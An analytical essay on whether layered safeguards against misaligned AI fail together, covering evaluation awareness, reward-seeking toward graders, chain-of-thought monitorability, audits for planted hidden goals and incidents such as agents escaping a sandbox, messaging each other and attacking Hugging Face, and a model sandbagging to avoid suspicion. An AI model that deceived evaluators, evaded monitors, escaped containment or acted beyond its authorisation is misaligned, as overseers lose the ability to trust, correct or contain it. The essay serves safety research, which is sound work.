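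Training complicates the comparison because it is a search with many tries and constant feedback. A model may produce millions of answers in training, and the training process adjusts its weights according to how well they score, without the model having to remember any of them. But the search favors whatever scores well, which may or may not help a hidden goal. Training is good evidence for the selection route, but weaker evidence that a model could plan its way past a new check.

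How many tries a deployed model gets depends partly on what its developer does after catching it. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 2% chance of passing all the checks. If the developer stops using the model the first time it is caught, the chance that it ever succeeds is 2%. If the developer instead treats each catch as a software fault, makes a small correction and redeploys the model with the same tendency, the chance of at least one success in 35 independent attempts is about 51%. A stack of checks that would be weak against someone with unlimited accounts could therefore be strong against a model, provided that the developer stops using the model after the first catch.

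The experiments with human attackers are most useful here as a warning about test results, since a misaligned model could also act in situations that the tests left out. Their success rates and costs don't apply to such a model, because they depend on attempts and feedback that it may not have.

### Whether more layers still help

Advocates of layered safety seldom claim that the layers are independent. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, and that developers will need many layers of protection before and after deployment. Shah and colleagues likewise expect any training method to leave holes. Their first line of defense is to try to train an aligned model. Their second is meant to limit the harm if that fails, by treating the model like an untrusted employee whose access is restricted and whose actions are recorded and monitored.

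The two lines overlap, however. The first relies on *amplified oversight*, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. In the second, a low-compute monitor passes suspicious actions to more capable monitors, which may also use amplified oversight. A blind spot in that method could therefore weaken both lines. Actions that the low-compute monitor doesn't flag also never reach the more capable ones, as with the probe that screens traffic for Anthropic's classifier.

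Shah and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say that any argument for relying on AI monitors must hold even if the monitors are misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect. They also limit their plan to capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale. They assume that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so developers can find a failing layer before it matters most. If a new model could defeat several checks that had worked on the previous one, developers might not find the failures in time.

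OpenAI says it tests its safeguards separately and end to end. The end-to-end tests could reveal joint failures that separate tests miss. Four of the layers it lists train the same model to hold core safety values, follow instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist adversarial inputs. In another essay, OpenAI calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because more capable models will face situations increasingly unlike those in training. Such a situation could defeat all four layers together, which is the failure mode Dung and Mai found in six of their seven techniques. OpenAI's other layers, such as monitoring and information security, don't depend on the model's training in the same way. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI rebuilt its safety system in 2026 around defense in depth and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

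Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, supports layering defenses, though he expects each layer to be unreliable. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is appealing because a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but its internal activity should be much harder to fake. Nanda once believed that this made interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that the tools have errors of their own, and that researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they haven't missed it. He still values interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal", because it may catch something that tests of behavior miss. He aims to make deception harder and riskier for a model, without any guarantee of detecting it.

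Nanda also lists checks that target particular steps of the deception argument. A developer could edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested, and see whether its behavior changes. The developer could also question many copies that can't communicate with each other and look for inconsistencies. In a reply to the essay, one reader warns that results from research models may be too optimistic. Companies put far more effort than researchers into making a model sound friendly, so a commercial model may have learned much more thoroughly to give reassuring answers.

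The critics' main claim is that the same ability could defeat all the layers. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz worries that "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". If alignment training fails in a very capable model, he expects the model to get around safety testing, safeguards during use, monitoring and later investigation, because the skills that defeat one of these mostly defeat the others. He would count them as at most one extra chance to catch the problem. Suppose alignment training and each of those four layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.001%. If the four layers together count as only one, it is 1%, a thousand times higher.

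Mowshowitz still supports layering, and expects it to help with misuse and with strange failures that involve no ill intent. OscarD goes further and argues that one very secure layer may be better than many weak ones against an intelligent adversary. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop government hackers who knew of security holes that nobody else had found. For a system far more intelligent than people, OscarD would prefer one strong, easily checked safety argument over several vaguer ones, but concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may contain unnoticed flaws. Another reader replies that in safety engineering, extra barriers are not an excuse for weak ones. OscarD answers that developers must choose where to use their limited resources.

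The disagreement depends largely on whether different checks require different abilities to defeat. A better understanding of people would probably help a model pass interviews and behavioral tests and write reasoning that looks innocent, so Mowshowitz's claim is plausible for those checks. Questioning copies of a model separately could also fail, because they may give the same false answer without communicating. The claim is less convincing for probes and access limits, because a model that understands them perfectly may still be unable to alter its internal activity or open a connection the developer has removed.

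## What tests and incidents with AI models show about joint failure of checks

None of the studies or incident reports discussed here measured how often a model with a known fault and a reason to hide it passes several alignment checks together. That joint miss rate would test the argument directly. The closest evidence is a 2025 Anthropic audit, which tested whether people could find a planted goal, but not how often different checks missed it together. The other evidence concerns separate steps of the argument, such as whether models notice tests and how training affects the checks.

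### Models that notice the test

A model that can recognize tests could behave well in all of them just because it knows it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that in an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo and OpenAI also found evidence that this awareness made covert behavior less likely, so a model will tend to look better in tests it recognizes. In the same project, they trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may have come from the model recognizing more of the tests.

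OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, and has seen it increase in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and a well-behaved model may do it often. But a model can't deliberately evade monitoring without it, and OpenAI warns that it may not stay visible in what models write.

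If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that can affect any behavioral test, because all such tests judge what the model does after it has interpreted the situation. The average recognition rate doesn't show how often recognition undermines a whole set of tests, since a model may recognize all the tests built on one template. A model may also mention a test without behaving differently because of it, or notice one without saying so.

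A search of the training data doesn't have this weakness, because the data is the same whether or not the model later spots a test. Checks of internal activity partly have it. A probe might detect that the model has recognized a test, even if the model never writes about it. But a probe that looks for deceptive plans may find nothing during a test, because a model that has decided to behave well for now has no such plan to carry out.

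More recent figures are higher, though they come from tests chosen to bring the habit out. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined two checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) from the run that led to o3. The checkpoints reasoned in writing about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their work, in 30–32% of transcripts, and took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a checkpoint aimed its actions at the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning, and someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this.

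Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The submitted answer hid this, but the model's written reasoning revealed it, so the check on the answer and the check on the reasoning did not fail together.

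### Pleasing whoever is grading

Several checks could also fail together if training has taught a model to satisfy graders, even if the model has no hidden long-term goal. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as an aligned one, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

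One method tests how much a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then get a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The more their honesty differs, the more it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

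| Checkpoint from the o3 run | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would look fairly honest whenever it believed it was being graded for honesty. Most alignment tests, and many interviews and monitors, probably give it that impression. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model in training, an evaluator's scoring program and a monitor in deployment as graders, so one disposition could let a model pass all three. They conclude that good scores on alignment tests may no longer distinguish a robustly aligned model from a reward-seeking one.

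These checkpoints had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, but the strength of the trend varied between them. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training a smaller OpenAI model to cheat on its tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. It is still unclear how much of this tendency ordinary safety training would remove. Højmark and colleagues suspect it may not be enough, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gives the training process nothing to penalize.

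Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can distort the measurement, because a capable model may treat the statement as a trap and choose the answer it predicts the evaluators want, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript. To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs through training.

### Keeping a check out of training

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for its visible reasoning can train it to hide misbehavior rather than stop misbehaving. If the grader scores the reasoning during reinforcement learning, a model loses points for writing about cheating. It can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. If the grader scores only the result, the model isn't penalized for writing about cheating, so a separate monitor that reads the reasoning is more likely to detect it.

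OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind aviation regulators expect. OpenAI describes it as something to work toward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also say developers should set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognize when they are being tested.

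Companies have already accidentally broken the rule about graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders could see the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic had made the same mistake in training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. That is reassuring about OpenAI's models, but both companies had believed they were keeping a check separate from training when they weren't, so a developer's intention to do this is not enough for a safety case.

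Even with the graders blinded, the separation is incomplete because the same network produces the reasoning and the actions, so pressure on one may change the other. The threshold for test recognition could also backfire, since a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it mentions tests less often may end up with one that still notices them without saying so.

How well a check works depends partly on what the developer does when a model fails it. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a faulty model, and a check misses 10% of faulty models and never flags a sound one. A developer who discards each failed model and trains a new one from scratch will release a faulty model 2.4% of the time (0.02 / 0.82), however many runs it takes. The check's miss rate stays the same because its results don't influence the new runs. Retraining the failed model until it passes is cheaper, but it optimizes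 the model to pass the check, which can happen without fixing the fault.

OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was sometimes dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI canceled the release in September 2026 and said it hoped to run further reinforcement learning from the same base model. This would return to an earlier stage of training than patching the failed model would, without starting from scratch.

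The cancellation is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed at least one of its tests, whatever it could recognize about them. But only failures that some test detects can lead to a canceled release, so the case doesn't show how many other failures the same tests miss.

### Auditors against a planted goal

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides more direct counter-evidence. The researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from *reward models*, the programs that score answers in training, even by exploiting those programs' flaws, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams had to find out what the objective was. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies.

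All three teams with full access found the objective, and the fourth team, which had less access, did not. The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and studied its internal activity with *sparse autoencoders*, which break that activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The model had learned not to reveal the objective in conversation, but traces of it remained in the training data and internal activity. Critics of the argument would hope for this result from checks that work in different ways.

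Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. If access had no effect and three of the four teams would have succeeded anyway, the restricted team would still have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. The result also doesn't give a separate miss rate for each method, because each successful team could use all of them and follow a clue from one to another.

The model was also easier to audit than the kind of model the argument is about. Its training data included documents about the flaws it had learned to exploit, so a team that searched the data well could find the objective stated almost outright. An objective that emerged by accident would leave no such documents. The model hid its objective because the researchers had trained it to, rather than because it had worked out that hiding the objective would help achieve it. The auditors also knew there was something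 to find, which a developer checking a new model doesn't know.

A larger successor, *AuditBench* (2026), contains 56 models with planted behaviors that they don't confess to when asked. An AI agent audited them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, particularly when a second model generated varied prompts. Tools that read internal activity sometimes helped, but less than their results in isolation had suggested. Models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned from examples, which supports the worry that the 2025 model was an easy case. A check of internals may therefore not catch everything that behavioral checks miss.

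Auditors have since begun to work on models in which nobody planted anything. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about attempts to subvert its control:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
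- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Apollo's list sensibly draws on different kinds of evidence, but the record of internal use is only as good as the monitoring. Suppose a developer initially sees a 5% chance that a model attempts subversion, then finds no attempts in the logs. Its estimate should fall to 0.5% if monitors would have caught attempts 90% of the time, but only to 3.6% if they would have caught them 30% of the time. Losing monitorability therefore weakens two of the four claims together.

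In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess these claims from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will separately examine those of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they will get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

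### GPT-6 Astra and its written reasoning

In March 2026, checking models' written reasoning still looked fairly safe. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a test of whether models can control their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words while solving a problem. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of reasoning.

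OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

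OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. They show that Astra has the ability to do so but are not evidence that it has a hidden goal. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, which also reports a decline in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations.

Meanwhile, Astra's alignment scores improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the monitoring system relied on written reasoning, some of this improvement could be an artifact of weaker detection. Suppose two models each do something seriously wrong in 100 tasks. A monitor that catches 80 of the first model's cases and 40 of the second's would raise half as many flags for the second, even though both misbehaved equally often. OpenAI doesn't say in its overview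 how much the flags depended on reasoning. Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope, so it may well be better aligned. Still, a developer should consider whether a less informative chain of thought explains part of the drop in flags.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can work out without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through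 their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Højmark and colleagues expect models to become more aware of their situation, and they expect this awareness to make reward-seeking easier for models to discover. If both expectations are right, behavioral tests and reasoning monitors would both weaken as models become more capable. Nobody has yet shown the two checks failing together in one model for this reason.

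Astra's architecture is a less certain explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

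OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment other than reading a model's reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitoring that starts with probes of internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. The probes provide evidence other than what the model writes. The reviewers are less clearly independent, because Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges favor models similar to themselves.

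### The Hugging Face incident

Several safeguards failed in the same incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cyberattack tasks when they escaped their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

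The barrier around the agents and the barriers between them failed. The agents' training did not stop them from attacking an outside company. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead anyone to intervene before the breach, which came more than 30 hours after the escape. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

These accounts show that the safeguards failed during one incident, but they don't document a single cause for all of the failures. METR found that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This motivation resembles the interest in graders that Højmark and colleagues measured, and is not evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

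The messages also matter because what one copy of the model learns can help hundreds of others, so their attempts are no longer independent. A model has fewer chances to learn than a human attacker if each copy starts fresh and works alone. A developer who relies on limited memory to slow an attack therefore has to keep the copies apart, and here that separation failed along with the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why a developer should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests come close to an adaptive attack on several containment layers together, though the models are following instructions to attack.

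OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring in place. In the replay, according to Business Today, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have left ample time to act. But a replay tests a safeguard on an incident its designers already know about, and the recorded agents can't change their behavior in response to the new monitor.

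*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate incident during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that none of OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had captured, and OpenAI paused access. The evaluations probably all missed these failures because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted than it would have in a short test. This would be a common cause that doesn't involve deception. When OpenAI replayed a small set of these cases, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

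In September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the live internet, but monitoring did not fail with them. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.
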